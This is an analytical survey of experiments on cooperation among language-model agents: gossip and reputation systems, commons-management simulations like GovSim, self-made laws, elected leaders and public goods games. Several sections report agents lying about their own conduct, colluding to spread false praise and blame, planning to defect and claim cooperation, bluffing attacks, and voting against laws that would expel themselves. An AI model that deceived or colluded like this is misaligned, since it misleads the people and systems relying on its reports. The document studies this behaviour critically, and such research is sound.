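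The discount factor gives a sharper test, because cooperation should vanish below 0.2. At *γ* = 0.1, DeepSeek in reasoning mode never cooperated and o4-mini did so 1% of the time. At 0.5, they cooperated 80% and 97% of the time. GPT-4o Mini cooperated in every round at both settings, so the discount factor evidently had no effect on it. Gemini and Kimi changed only moderately, and Llama cooperated less at 0.5 (1%) than at 0.1 (24%), the opposite of what theory predicts. The program always stopped after 36 rounds, so the discount factor affected the agents only as a number in the prompt.

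Gossip helped less reliably in a version where both partners choose at once, as in the prisoner's dilemma. DeepSeek in reasoning mode again cooperated in every round, but Llama's cooperation rate was 17%, compared with 94% in the donor game, and Gemini's was 23%. Zhu and colleagues also tested a market with six sellers and six buyers, in which sellers can save money by supplying low-quality goods and buyers post reviews. With DeepSeek in reasoning mode, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99%. With GPT-4o Mini, the share rose from 0% to 13%, and welfare did not improve. In an investment game, Kimi's agents never invested, with or without gossip.

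One further test deleted the standard prompt's explanation of how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. This left the strongest cooperators almost unchanged, but among the others, Llama fell from 94% to 58% and Gemini rose from 60% to 91%. A second test deleted the reflections, which reduced Kimi and Qwen to zero but raised Gemini to 98%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip is the main driver of cooperation. That is fair for the average, but for the weaker models, the wording and layout of the prompt mattered about as much.

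### Free-riders and liars

To test resistance to exploitation, Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defects and never gossips. The others helped it less as they met it more often and as complaints about it accumulated. This test is easier than it looks because an agent that refuses to help the free-rider risks nothing. The free-rider is the only witness to the refusal and writes no complaint, so Ana's problem with Ben can't arise.

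In a harder test, two colluding agents always defected, falsely praised each other and falsely criticized everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the colluders. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to cross-checking. An agent that Ana has helped can doubt a message that calls her a defector, and can then doubt the message's author. But if this test kept the rule that no pair meets twice, the colluders could praise each other only once, while several victims could report each of them. Colluders who met often, or who controlled many accounts, would be harder to catch.

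False messages also came from ordinary agents. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when he had just defected, and a Qwen agent condemned another who had cooperated. Many reports of defection were mild. In the two-sided game, reasoning models used a negative tone for 42.6% of the defections they witnessed, and chat models for 38.2%. A neutral message can still inform readers if it states what happened.

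Cooperation was much more fragile when donors could also post their own account of what they had done. Every model except DeepSeek in reasoning mode and Gemini cooperated less than it did with ordinary gossip, and cooperation collapsed in three of them.

| Model | Cooperation, ordinary gossip | Cooperation, donors also report | Donors' honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 100 | 100 | 100 |
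| o4-mini | 98 | 94 | 97 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99 | 92 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 94 | 73 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 71 | 90 |
| Kimi K2 | 73 | 22 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94 | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 0 | 36 |

Llama's cooperation and honesty rates are equal, which suggests that it claimed to have cooperated every time. One Qwen agent reasoned that it could defect in the first round and claim to have cooperated, because readers with no earlier record would not know whom to believe. Zhu and colleagues conclude that ALIGN still promotes cooperation for most models, but a fairer reading is that the chance to lie eliminated most of the cooperation in three of the eight models, even though the log also contained the recipient's report of the same act. Real sellers and service providers can usually describe their own conduct too.

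### A single digit in place of a message

Verbal gossip may do more than report who cooperated, because it also expresses approval or disapproval. Zhu and colleagues tested this by letting recipients post only a 1 or a 0. In one version, every agent's prompt said that 1 meant approval and 0 was a warning. In the other, the prompt gave the digits no meaning. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices.

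| Model | Written gossip | Digits with a shared meaning | Digits without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 94 | 100 | 87 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 47 | 26 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94 | 81 | 10 |
| Kimi K2 | 73 | 56 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 36 | 19 |
| o4-mini | 98 | 99 | 20 |

Most models did much worse when the prompt didn't define the signals. A pair of o4-mini agents shows why. The donor refused to help because nobody had established what the signals meant, so a good signal might not bring any reward. The recipient then posted a 0 to mark the refusal, which is how the other version of the prompt defines a 0. Both agents could guess the obvious meaning, but the donor couldn't rely on others to act on it.

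Zhu and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that digits with a shared meaning cannot fully replace written gossip. Four models did at least as well with the digits. The other four lost between 13 and 33 points, but with five runs each, none of those losses is much larger than its standard error. It is safer to conclude that a population needs a common understanding of its signals. Agents already have one for words, because they all learned from human writing what praise and complaint mean.

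### Reputations that decide who meets whom

An agent with a bad reputation can also lose its partners. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built this into RepuNet, a system described in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems). After each encounter, an agent writes a short description of its partner's reputation, with a score between −1 and 1. It does the same for itself, judging how others probably see it. It then decides whether to keep the tie that makes future meetings with that partner possible.

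The agent may also gossip to one listener of its choice, whereas ALIGN publishes every message. The listener rates the story's credibility on a five-point scale, based on the gossiper's reputation and how much earlier gossip the listener found unreliable. The listener then updates its opinion of the subject of the story and may cut an existing tie to them, but it can't form a new tie on hearsay alone.

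Ren and colleagues ran 20 agents, all using GPT-4o Mini, through three scenarios. In the first, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the second, residents of a hot region decided whether to join a programme to limit their electricity use. In the third, an investor entrusted money to a trustee, the money doubled, and the trustee could keep to the agreed split or break it. The table shows the share of agents that cooperated, joined or completed a successful investment, averaged over the last five rounds of five runs.

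| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Electricity programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, RepuNet also raised cooperation from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the full system, cooperative agents formed dense clusters, and agents with poor reputations became isolated.

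Most of the effect came from written reputations based on an agent's own encounters. Removing gossip lowered cooperation by only 2 to 4 points, about as much as the reported margins of error. Gossip without reputations was far less effective. Ren and colleagues' table shows cooperation of 26% to 46% without the reputation mechanism, with wide variation between runs, although their text says it fell below 20%. Agents in RepuNet can meet again, so they can repay a partner directly. The experiment is therefore better evidence for remembering and choosing partners than for indirect reciprocity among strangers.

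Ren and colleagues report that about 90% of the gossip in the electricity scenario was positive, and they contrast this with human gossip. But 85% of the agents joined the programme, so there was little to complain about. A fair comparison would be with gossip in an equally cooperative group of people.

### The ten altruists

Ren and colleagues wrote a personality for every agent in RepuNet, although they describe its reputations and networks as formed by the agents without human intervention and list cooperative clusters among its "emergent behaviors". In each scenario, ten of the 20 agents are rational and self-interested, and the other ten are altruistic or devoted to their community. Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet relies on altruists planted in advance. Some of the personality descriptions come close to specifying the result. In the electricity scenario, one resident is already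 eager to look into joining the programme and another is exploring how to sign up. The prompt for rating a reputation also lists "pro-sociality", the inclination to help and cooperate, among its three criteria, so the agents did not have to work out what deserves a good reputation.

The personalities can't be the whole explanation. The runs without RepuNet used the same personalities, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ended at 9%. It would have stayed at or above 50% if the ten altruists had kept cooperating. With RepuNet, the cooperation rate was 93%, so the selfish agents must have cooperated in at least 86% of their moves, even if the altruists always cooperated.

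The personalities limit what the experiment supports. The altruists were good partners from the first round, which gave selfish agents a reason to earn a good reputation. The results don't show whether a population of 20 selfish agents would have started cooperating. The prompts also partly explain the collapse of cooperation without RepuNet, since they described the selfish half of the prisoner's dilemma players as often maximising their own gains even at others' expense. Ren and colleagues show that reputation and partner choice can draw selfish agents into cooperation when half the population already wants it. Showing that reputation produces cooperation where there was none would require runs with no altruists and runs with no personalities.

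### Reputation against other remedies

*CoopEval* (2026) compares reputation with other mechanisms that give players a reason to cooperate. In its reputation condition, players face a new partner in each round and see that partner's past interactions, along with those of the partner's earlier partners. This lets them judge whether a past refusal to cooperate was selfish or deserved. The program supplies the records, so players cannot falsify them. The other conditions are repeated play with the same partner, a mediator to whom players can delegate their decision, and contracts under which players pay each other depending on their actions.

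The researchers prove that under each of the four remedies, any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game can itself become an equilibrium. Six recent models, all of which defected without any of these remedies, played four games in every possible match-up. Contracts and mediation were the most effective, and cooperation built on repetition deteriorated drastically when partners varied.

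Reputation's lower standing is understandable because a reputation helps a player only if strangers later act on it, while a contract changes the player's earnings immediately and a mediator chooses for the player. *CoopEval* also sets a harder task than ALIGN. In its prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up 1 and the other player gains 2, so sustaining cooperation requires the next round to count for at least half as much as the present one, compared with a fifth in ALIGN's donor game. ALIGN's agents also met only copies of themselves, which probably made it easier to predict how others would treat a player with a good reputation.

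### What the designers supplied and what the agents supplied

| | ALIGN | RepuNet | *CoopEval*, reputation condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of a stranger's record | Public messages from recipients | Gossip from one agent to another | True history from the program |
| Goals in the prompt | Selfish | Half selfish, half altruistic | Selfish |
| Choice of partners | None | Agents form and cut ties | None |
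| Population | Copies of one model | Copies of one model | Six models in every match-up |

ALIGN's designers supplied the log, the five tones and the warning that messages may affect later treatment. Because the agents already understood gossip, they were able to write the messages, decide to believe them and refuse someone with a bad record. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the cooperation may partly rest on assumptions about reputation, punishment and politeness that the models absorbed in training. *The Reciprocity Gradient* similarly distinguishes ALIGN's test of whether gossip can coordinate "already-capable agents" from the question of whether learners can discover reputation-based cooperation from their payoffs alone.

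The log would also have to change for a larger population. Every ALIGN agent reads the whole log, which is at most 5,400 words (36 messages of up to 150 words each), but a market with thousands of traders would produce far too many messages to read. Zhu and colleagues suggest storing the messages outside the prompt and retrieving only those relevant to the current partner. If the search retrieves only messages about the partner, an agent will see that Ana refused Ben but not that Ben was a known defector. The agent could then judge Ana only by her refusal, as image scoring does, unless the search also retrieved the records of the people she had refused.

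## Managing a shared resource without exhausting it

Fishers who share a lake can't punish one person by taking more fish without hurting the rest, so a record of who overfished is of limited use unless the group can also agree on limits and keep to them. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language model agents can do this, using a simulation called GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation).

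### Five fishers and one lake

Five agents with the same underlying model share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately names a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and the program removes all five catches at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish one ton at a time, at random, until none remain. Otherwise, the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100. A stock below 5 tons counts as collapsed and never recovers. A run lasts at most 12 months, but the prompt describes the agents' goal as maximising their income over "many months", so they can't reason backwards from a known final month.

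After each harvest, the program, speaking as a "mayor", announces what everyone caught, and the agents hold a group chat. Each agent then notes what it needs to remember, such as an agreed limit, and the program includes these notes in later prompts. The pasture and pollution scenarios use the same arithmetic as the fishing scenario. In the pasture scenario, the agents are shepherds who decide how many flocks to put on shared grass, and in the pollution scenario, they own factories that pollute a shared river.

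The sustainability threshold is the largest total catch that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's. Because the fish left in the lake double each month, the threshold is half the stock, or a tenth of the stock per agent. Each agent can take 10 tons when the lake holds 100, but only 8 when it holds 80.

Small excesses add up quickly. If each of the five takes 12 tons from a full lake, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. The same catch next month leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents ask for 60 tons and empty the lake. They end up with an average of 32 tons each, whereas taking 10 tons a month for a year would have given each of them 120.

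A single agent can still gain by overfishing. Suppose Ana takes 20 tons from a full lake while the others take 10 each. The 40 tons left grow to 80, and if all five agents take only 6 tons each the next month, the lake refills. Over the two months, Ana catches 26 tons instead of 20, and the others catch 16 each. Even an agent that foresees this has a selfish reason to overfish if it expects the others to help restore the stock.

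### Which models kept the stock alive

Piatti and colleagues ran each scenario five times with each model. The survival rate is the share of runs that last all 12 months. The table shows the number of such runs for the five models that had at least one.

| Model | Fishing (of 5) | Pasture (of 5) | Pollution (of 5) | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 | 46.7% |
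| GPT-4 Turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 | 40.0% |
| Qwen 110B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.7% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus differed by one completed run out of 15. The other models, including GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, completed no runs, and most of them emptied the stock in the first month, before the agents had talked to each other. The models were set to give their most likely answer, and the first prompt hardly changed between runs, so five collapses in the first month are closer to one observation than to five.

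GPT-4 Turbo preserved the lake every time but never the pasture, although a model that understood the arithmetic should do equally well in every scenario. Piatti and colleagues suggest that fishing is easier because agents track only one quantity, whereas shepherds must consider both sheep and grass. That doesn't explain why Claude 3 Opus did best on the pasture.

Agents can also preserve the lake but underuse it. GPT-4o's fishers each caught only 71 tons over the year, about 6 a month, while GPT-4 Turbo's each caught 109.

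Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing scenario with three runs per model. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o again kept the fish stock going for 12 months in every run, and GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and four Llama models again exhausted it within two months. Of the models they added, DeepSeek-V3 sustained the stock for the full year with almost the maximum catch, but GPT-4o Mini emptied the lake in the first month. Translating the prompts into Japanese, which they thought might encourage cooperation, changed little. They didn't repeat the pasture and pollution scenarios, where the original results were worse and more erratic.

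### A greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues tested whether established cooperation can withstand a selfish agent. They let four GPT-4o agents play for three months, then added a fifth that was prompted to want only to make money and not to care if the fish ran out. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average length of a run fell from 9.3 months to 6.6.

The average combines five fishing runs, which all survived the newcomer, with ten runs in the other two scenarios, which all collapsed. In one fishing run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month and then caught less after the others raised the matter in the chat.

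In this experiment, the prompt for the four original agents also included a statement that they cared about their village and its people, which the ordinary GovSim prompt lacks. Some of their resilience may therefore come from this instruction. A control run with five caring villagers and no newcomer would have made the experiment cleaner.

### What talk contributed

Piatti and colleagues removed the chat for the four models with survival rates above 10% and found that communication reduced overuse by 22 percentage points. (Their introduction gives 21, but the results section and conclusion both give 22.) Averaged over the four models and three scenarios, about 24% of harvests exceeded the sustainable level with chat and about 45% without it.

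The measure looks faulty, though. A run that ends after one month contains five harvests, so by the published formula its overuse must be a multiple of 20%. Claude 3 Haiku's groups always collapsed in the first month, yet their overuse was 35.71% in every run of every scenario. That is 5 out of 14, so the program seems to have counted nine entries that were not harvests. If those entries came from the chat, deleting the chat would raise the percentage even if the agents fished the same way. Curvo and colleagues report 100% overuse for Llama 3 70B in the fishing scenario, where the original figure was 39%, which also suggests that the original measure was too low for runs with chat.

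Survival time is a safer measure. Groups without talk lasted one month less on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some models did much worse without talk. Claude 3 Opus lasted 10.2 months on the pasture with talk and 2.3 without it, and GPT-4o's time in the pollution scenario fell from 9.2 months to 2.4. But at the lake, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo lasted 12 months either way, and Claude 3 Opus and Qwen 110B lasted longer without talk. Talk probably helps strong models where they would otherwise struggle, but the experiment doesn't show that it is essential in general.

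The agents used the chat mostly to negotiate. GPT-4 Turbo sorted their messages into categories and labelled 54% as negotiation, 45% as information and 1% as excuses or punishment, though the paper's introduction gives the share of negotiation as 62%. A researcher who checked 100 messages agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's more detailed labels 72% of the time.

Curvo and colleagues grouped GPT-4o Mini, which overfishes, with models that don't. These groups show more directly how talk influences behaviour, because one agent visibly acts differently after a conversation.

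| Group | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o Mini | 3 of 3 | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o Mini | 1 of 3 | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o Mini | 0 of 3 | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o Mini | 0 of 3 | 1.3 |
| 4 GPT-4 Turbo, 1 GPT-4o Mini | 0 of 3 | 3.7 |

In one run, a GPT-4o Mini agent fishing with four DeepSeek agents took 20 tons of fish in the first month. A DeepSeek agent proposed a limit of 10 tons each, and the GPT-4o Mini agent agreed, provided the others did the same. In runs with three or more overfishers, the lake was usually empty before anyone could propose a limit.

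However, an agreed limit of 10 tons per agent is safe only when the lake is full. If four agents take 10 tons and one takes 20 in the first month, the lake holds 80 at the start of the second. If everyone then takes 10 each month, it holds 60 in the third month and 20 in the fourth, and the fourth harvest empties it. That may be why a group of four GPT-4 Turbo agents and one GPT-4o Mini agent lasted only 3.7 months on average. The DeepSeek agents took less than their share when they needed to, which let the stock recover.

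### A hint about what happens if everyone does it

Piatti and colleagues also tried to improve cooperation with universalisation, an idea from moral philosophy in which a person judges an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. A fisher who wants to take as much as possible would then realise that the fish would run out if all five people did the same.

The agents didn't have to ask that question themselves. The program added a sentence to their memory saying that the lake's population would shrink if everyone fished more than a certain number of tons, set to the sustainable limit for the current stock. When the lake was full, the limit was 10. On average, groups given this hint lasted 4 months longer, and each agent gathered 29 more units. Curvo and colleagues also found that the hint helped at the lake, where GPT-4o Mini's survival rose from 1 month to 12 and every agent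 caught the full 120 tons.

This doesn't show that moral reasoning caused the improvement, because the hint also gives away the answer. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which tests another way of coordinating agents in GovSim, leaves the hint out for this reason.

 The hint would, in its words, hand agents the reasoning "from outside".

The pattern of gains also suggests that the number mattered. With the hint, GPT-4o's cautious fishers raised their yearly catch from 71 tons to 117, so it led them to take more as well as serving as a caution against overfishing. Piatti and colleagues tested only the combination of the question and the number. A better experiment would have one group answer the question without a number and give another group the number without any mention of everyone else.

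The hint didn't work for every model. Llama 2 7B and 13B still collapsed in the first month in almost every case. Llama 3 70B lasted 12 months instead of 1 in the fishing and pollution scenarios, but on the pasture it collapsed in the first month with or without the hint.

### Foresight or greed

Piatti and colleagues attribute most collapses to agents' inability to foresee the long-term effects of their actions on the group. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a study of agents with unequal power over a shared resource, repeats this explanation and cites work by Nguyen and colleagues in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences preserved a resource better.

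The main evidence comes from four tests that Piatti and colleagues gave the models outside the simulation. In one, the model had to predict how many fish there would be next month. In another, it had to choose how much to catch. In the other two, it had to find the largest catch per fisher that would keep the stock from shrinking, but only in one was it told that all the fishers would catch the same amount. They interpret success without that information as the ability to form beliefs about other agents.

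Models that did well on these tests also lasted longer in GovSim. The introduction gives a correlation of 0.83 between survival time and forming beliefs about others. The results section gives an R² of 0.82, meaning that a linear fit to the test scores accounts for 82% of the variance in survival time. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.91, so the 0.83 is probably also an R².

The relationship is less informative than it looks. With most models, the resource collapsed after about one month, so a few strong models determine the fitted line. Almost any test that only the strongest models of 2024 could pass would produce a similar line. The test of "beliefs" is also mainly arithmetic, since a model can pass by assuming that everyone takes an equal share.

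The results for individual models are evidence against a simple failure of foresight as the reason groups exhaust the resource. The table shows how often each model worked out the safe catch without being told that all catches were equal, how often it chose a safe catch when asked how much it would take, and how long its groups lasted.

| Model and scenario | Works out the safe catch | Chooses a safe catch | Months survived |
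|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fishing | 100% | 53% | 12.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus, pasture | 94% | 13% | 10.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, pollution | 99% | 10% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, fishing | 76% | 4% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, pollution | 97% | 3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5, fishing | 1% | 1% | 1.4 |

GPT-3.5 fits the explanation well, because it couldn't find the safe catch even when asked for it. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B could nearly always find the safe amount in the pollution scenario, but they still ruined the river in the first month. They had the ability but evidently didn't use it when the prompt only asked them to pick a number. That would also explain why a one-line hint was enough to keep Llama 3 70B from ruining the river.

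Greed doesn't explain these collapses well either. The prompt asked agents to maximise their long-run income, and each agent in a group that empties the lake in the first month gets 20 tons instead of 120. A greedy agent with foresight might take somewhat more than its share, as Ana did, but it wouldn't want the lake to collapse.

A model that passes all four tests might still empty the lake out of distrust. If Ana expects the other four to ask for everything, she expects the lake to be emptied whatever she does. Asking for 10 tons would then get her at most 10, while asking for 100 would get her about 20. Everyone asking for everything is therefore an equilibrium, just as universal refusal is in the donor game. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) treats overuse as a coordination failure of this kind, and cites experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so required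 no sacrifice. The four tests can't detect distrust because none of them measures what a model expects the others to take.

Curvo and colleagues reversed the fishing scenario. Five housemates had to remove accumulating trash before it made the house unlivable, and removing it reduced their own payoffs. The arithmetic stayed the same, but nearly all the models passed. Llama 2 13B, which had emptied the lake in one month, kept the house habitable for 12 months in every run. The researchers attribute the difference to loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to obtain an equal gain.

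Weak models may simply answer with large numbers, for whatever reason, which would empty the lake but keep the house clean. The trash scenario therefore doesn't show that they can plan ahead. It is evidence against greed, though, since a selfish housemate would leave the work to others. The best explanation of the 2024 collapses is that weak models couldn't work out the safe catch and stronger ones often didn't try. Distrust may also have contributed, but nobody has measured its effect.

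### Newer models that write their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a harsher version of the fishing scenario with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. Each agent needs 7 tons a month. An agent that catches less must use its savings, and one that can't cover the shortfall leaves the game for good. A full lake can sustain a total catch of 50 tons a month, and five agents need only 35. But once the stock falls below 70 tons, the five can't all meet their needs without shrinking it further, unless they have savings.

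Even with a lake that could feed everyone, only 21 of the 40 runs lasted 12 months without anyone starving. In another eight, the lake lasted but at least one agent starved. Rehm added a rule, so the results can't fairly be compared directly with those from 2024, and five of the eight models are the small versions of their families. Still, newer models don't reliably preserve a shared resource by default. Willis and colleagues found a similar problem with simulated users, whose assistants ran on three recent small models. The assistants used a shared resource well in groups of four and badly in groups of 64.

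Rehm then let the agents govern themselves. After each harvest, an agent could propose a law, written as a short computer program, that changed catch limits, moved money, imposed penalties or expelled a member. The system tested each law on a copy of the game and showed voters the results. If a majority approved, the law took effect and stayed in force.

With a plentiful lake, the share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 52.5% to 75%. This is not strong evidence of a real gain, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time, or 21% of the time after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made. Five of the eight models improved and one got worse.

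Self-government barely helped when the lake could no longer feed everyone. In the harshest version, its capacity fell until it could sustain a catch of only 28 tons, just enough for four agents. None of the 40 runs avoided starvation without laws, and one did with them. The agents often proposed laws to expel members but passed only 3.4% of them. Of the 118 proposed laws whose preview named the members to be expelled, 91 would have removed at least two, although removing one would have been enough in the long run.

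A lack of foresight is unlikely to explain this failure, because the agents had identified the problem and written a remedy. Self-interest played a part. In seven of the eight models, agents were less likely to vote for their own law if the preview showed that it would expel them. Agents using Qwen 3.5 122B approved their own law 85% of the time when it expelled someone else and 3% of the time when it expelled them.

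Reluctance to harm a named person may also matter. Rehm replayed a law with small changes and found that 8% of voters approved it when the preview named who would be expelled immediately, compared with 55% when the expulsion would happen in a later round and the preview showed no one leaving. Oversight doesn't fully explain the difference, since two thirds of those who voted on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons. Instructions had an even larger effect. In the harshest conditions, agents accepted their own expulsion 34% of the time with no added note, 91% with a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% with a note about self-interest.

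In the harshest version, the share of runs without starvation rose to 27.5% when agents could reason at length before they proposed and voted, and the group had a reserve of 100 tons' worth of resources that it could share out by law. With the reserve, agents almost stopped proposing expulsions, and all five members survived in ten runs.

### Elected leaders

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande et al., 2026) adds elections to GovSim. Each month, four candidates write a plan for managing the resource, and the other agents vote. The winner's plan appears in every agent's prompt, but the winner can only persuade the others, whereas Rehm's laws are binding. Each agent still decides privately how much to take. The fish left in the lake also multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3 instead of always doubling, so 50 tons may grow to 100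 or not at all.

Across several strong models, elected leadership raised the groups' total harvest by 55.4% and their survival time by 128.6%. These gains are relative, so groups with leaders could still have failed. For example, a group that lasted two months without a leader would collapse after about 4.6 months if its survival time rose by 128.6%.

Part of the benefit of elections may come from timing. In GovSim, agents can't talk until after the first harvest, and most of the weak models emptied the lake during that harvest. With elections, everyone sees a plan before it. Letting the agents talk before fishing, without electing anyone, would show how much the leader adds.

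The candidates' prompts also explain part of the result. Faulkner and colleagues gave each candidate a personality on a scale from altruistic (favouring the group even when this leaves the candidate worse off) to competitive (trying to do better than the others). Every slate included at least one candidate whose prompt put the group's reward first, and voters chose such candidates most often. The voters had neutral prompts, so their preference is informative, but the candidates proposed generous plans because their prompts told them to put the group first.

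### Whether the talk is honest

Agents in GovSim can't hide a broken promise, because the mayor accurately announces every catch. Piatti and colleagues built in an option to turn off the announcements, which would let agents lie about their catches, but reported no results for it. In Faulkner and colleagues' work, leaders have more room to deceive because only the leader sees the true catches each month. It may misreport them to hide its own overfishing, although rivals can accuse it once the earlier figures become available.

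*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) measured dishonesty directly in a more hostile game. Twenty agents, all using GPT-5 Mini, build up clean industry, polluting industry and military strength, and can attack their neighbours in a network. Pollution and military strength use up a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out. The prompt also includes the false claim that agents can regenerate the biosphere.

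In some versions, agents could announce whether they would attack next turn, and whom. The researchers counted an announcement as false if the agent then did something else. Agents made false announcements even when the prompt didn't mention lying. They made more when the prompt explicitly allowed it, mainly as bluffs and diversions rather than as promises of peace to neighbours they then attacked.

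Announcements still helped the group as a whole. The share of runs that ended in extinction fell from 40% to 7%, and 42% of the biosphere remained at the end instead of 26%. But agents attacked slightly more often, and the share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%. Some of the benefit to the biosphere may therefore have come from having fewer agents to use it up.

A record of how truthful each neighbour had been also helped, reducing extinction from 13% of runs to none and leaving more of the biosphere intact. The program compiled this record, so agents could rely on it, unlike agents' reports of their own conduct in Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiments. Slightly more of the biosphere remained when agents were allowed to lie.

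Calling the false announcements "lying" overstates the evidence of deceit. Agents could see their neighbours' announcements before they acted, so an agent that announced an attack and then held back may have changed its mind. Distinguishing deceit from a change of mind would require looking at the reasoning an agent gave when it made the announcement, but Bhandary and colleagues chose to compare only announcements and actions.

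## Public goods games with rewards and punishments

Costly punishment lets an agent discipline a free-rider without harming the rest of the group, unlike retaliation in the lake game. The whole group gains from the punishment, but only the punisher pays for it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language model agents would pay to punish free-riders, adapting a game that the economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach had run with people in 2006.

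### Two groups and fifteen rounds

Seven agents running the same model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins either a group whose members can sanction one another or a group without sanctions. It receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its group's pot. The program multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally among that group's members. Members of the sanctioning group then see what each of the others contributed, and can spend up to 20 more tokens on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment takes 3 from the recipient.

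An agent that contributes *c* in a group of *N* members earns, in the first stage,

(20 − *c*) + 1.6 × (total contributions) / *N*

and in the second stage,

20 − (tokens spent on others) + (rewards received) − 3 × (punishments received).

If all seven agents in the group contribute everything, the pot of 140 grows to 224, each receives 32, and the second stage adds 20, for a total of 52. If nobody contributes, each earns 40. An agent gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributes, so a lone free-rider among six full contributors earns the most. It keeps its 20 tokens, receives 27.4 from the pot and 20 from the second stage, and ends with 67.4, while the contributors end with 47.4.

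The free-rider earns 15.4 more than it would by contributing, so the others need to assign it six punishment tokens, which deduct 18, to make free-riding less profitable than contributing. The table shows what each agent earns if all seven are in the sanctioning group.

| Situation | Contributor who punishes | Contributor who doesn't | Free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven contribute | – | 52 | – |
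| One free-rides, nobody punishes | – | 47.4 | 67.4 |
| One free-rides, six spend 1 token each | 46.4 | – | 49.4 |
| One free-rides, five spend 1 token each | 46.4 | 47.4 | 52.4 |
| Nobody contributes | – | – | 40 |

Suppose Ana, one of the six contributors, leaves the punishing to the other five. She saves 1 token, and the free-rider ends up with 52.4, slightly more than it would have earned by contributing. If everyone reasons as Ana does, nobody punishes. This is the second-order free-rider problem, which unconditional helpers cause in the donor game. Ana could still gain from punishing if it made the free-rider contribute from then on, since her share of those 20 tokens would be 4.6 in every later round. But that holds only if the other five also punish and her token is the one that makes free-riding worse than contributing.

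Rewards make the problem worse. To match what free-riding earns, each contributor would need about 16 tokens in rewards every round, which the six others could provide by giving three each. Every agent would then spend 18 tokens and get 18 back. Ana could keep her 18 and still collect the others' rewards for contributing, so shirking saves her 18 tokens instead of 1. Agents must also give rewards every round, whereas a threat of punishment costs nothing once everyone contributes.

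In *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007), human participants chose between a group without sanctions and a group that allowed either only rewards or only punishment. When the second group allowed only rewards, cooperation started fairly high but fell to low levels. When it allowed only punishment, cooperation lasted, after heavy losses from punishment in the early rounds.

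In the game with language model agents, the program gives every agent a new identifying number each round and allows no messages. Each agent sees its own last five rounds and an anonymous list of what everyone did. Agents therefore can't recognize who free-rode in an earlier round, or who contributed but failed to punish, so they can't act on each other's reputations as they do in the donor game.

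### Who receives the extra 20 tokens

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe the extra 20 tokens as an endowment for members of the sanctioning group. If only members received it, an agent would earn 20 more tokens a round by joining, regardless of its view of sanctions. That is more than the 12-token difference in payoff between full cooperation and none. The group's popularity would then be very weak evidence that agents favor sanctions.

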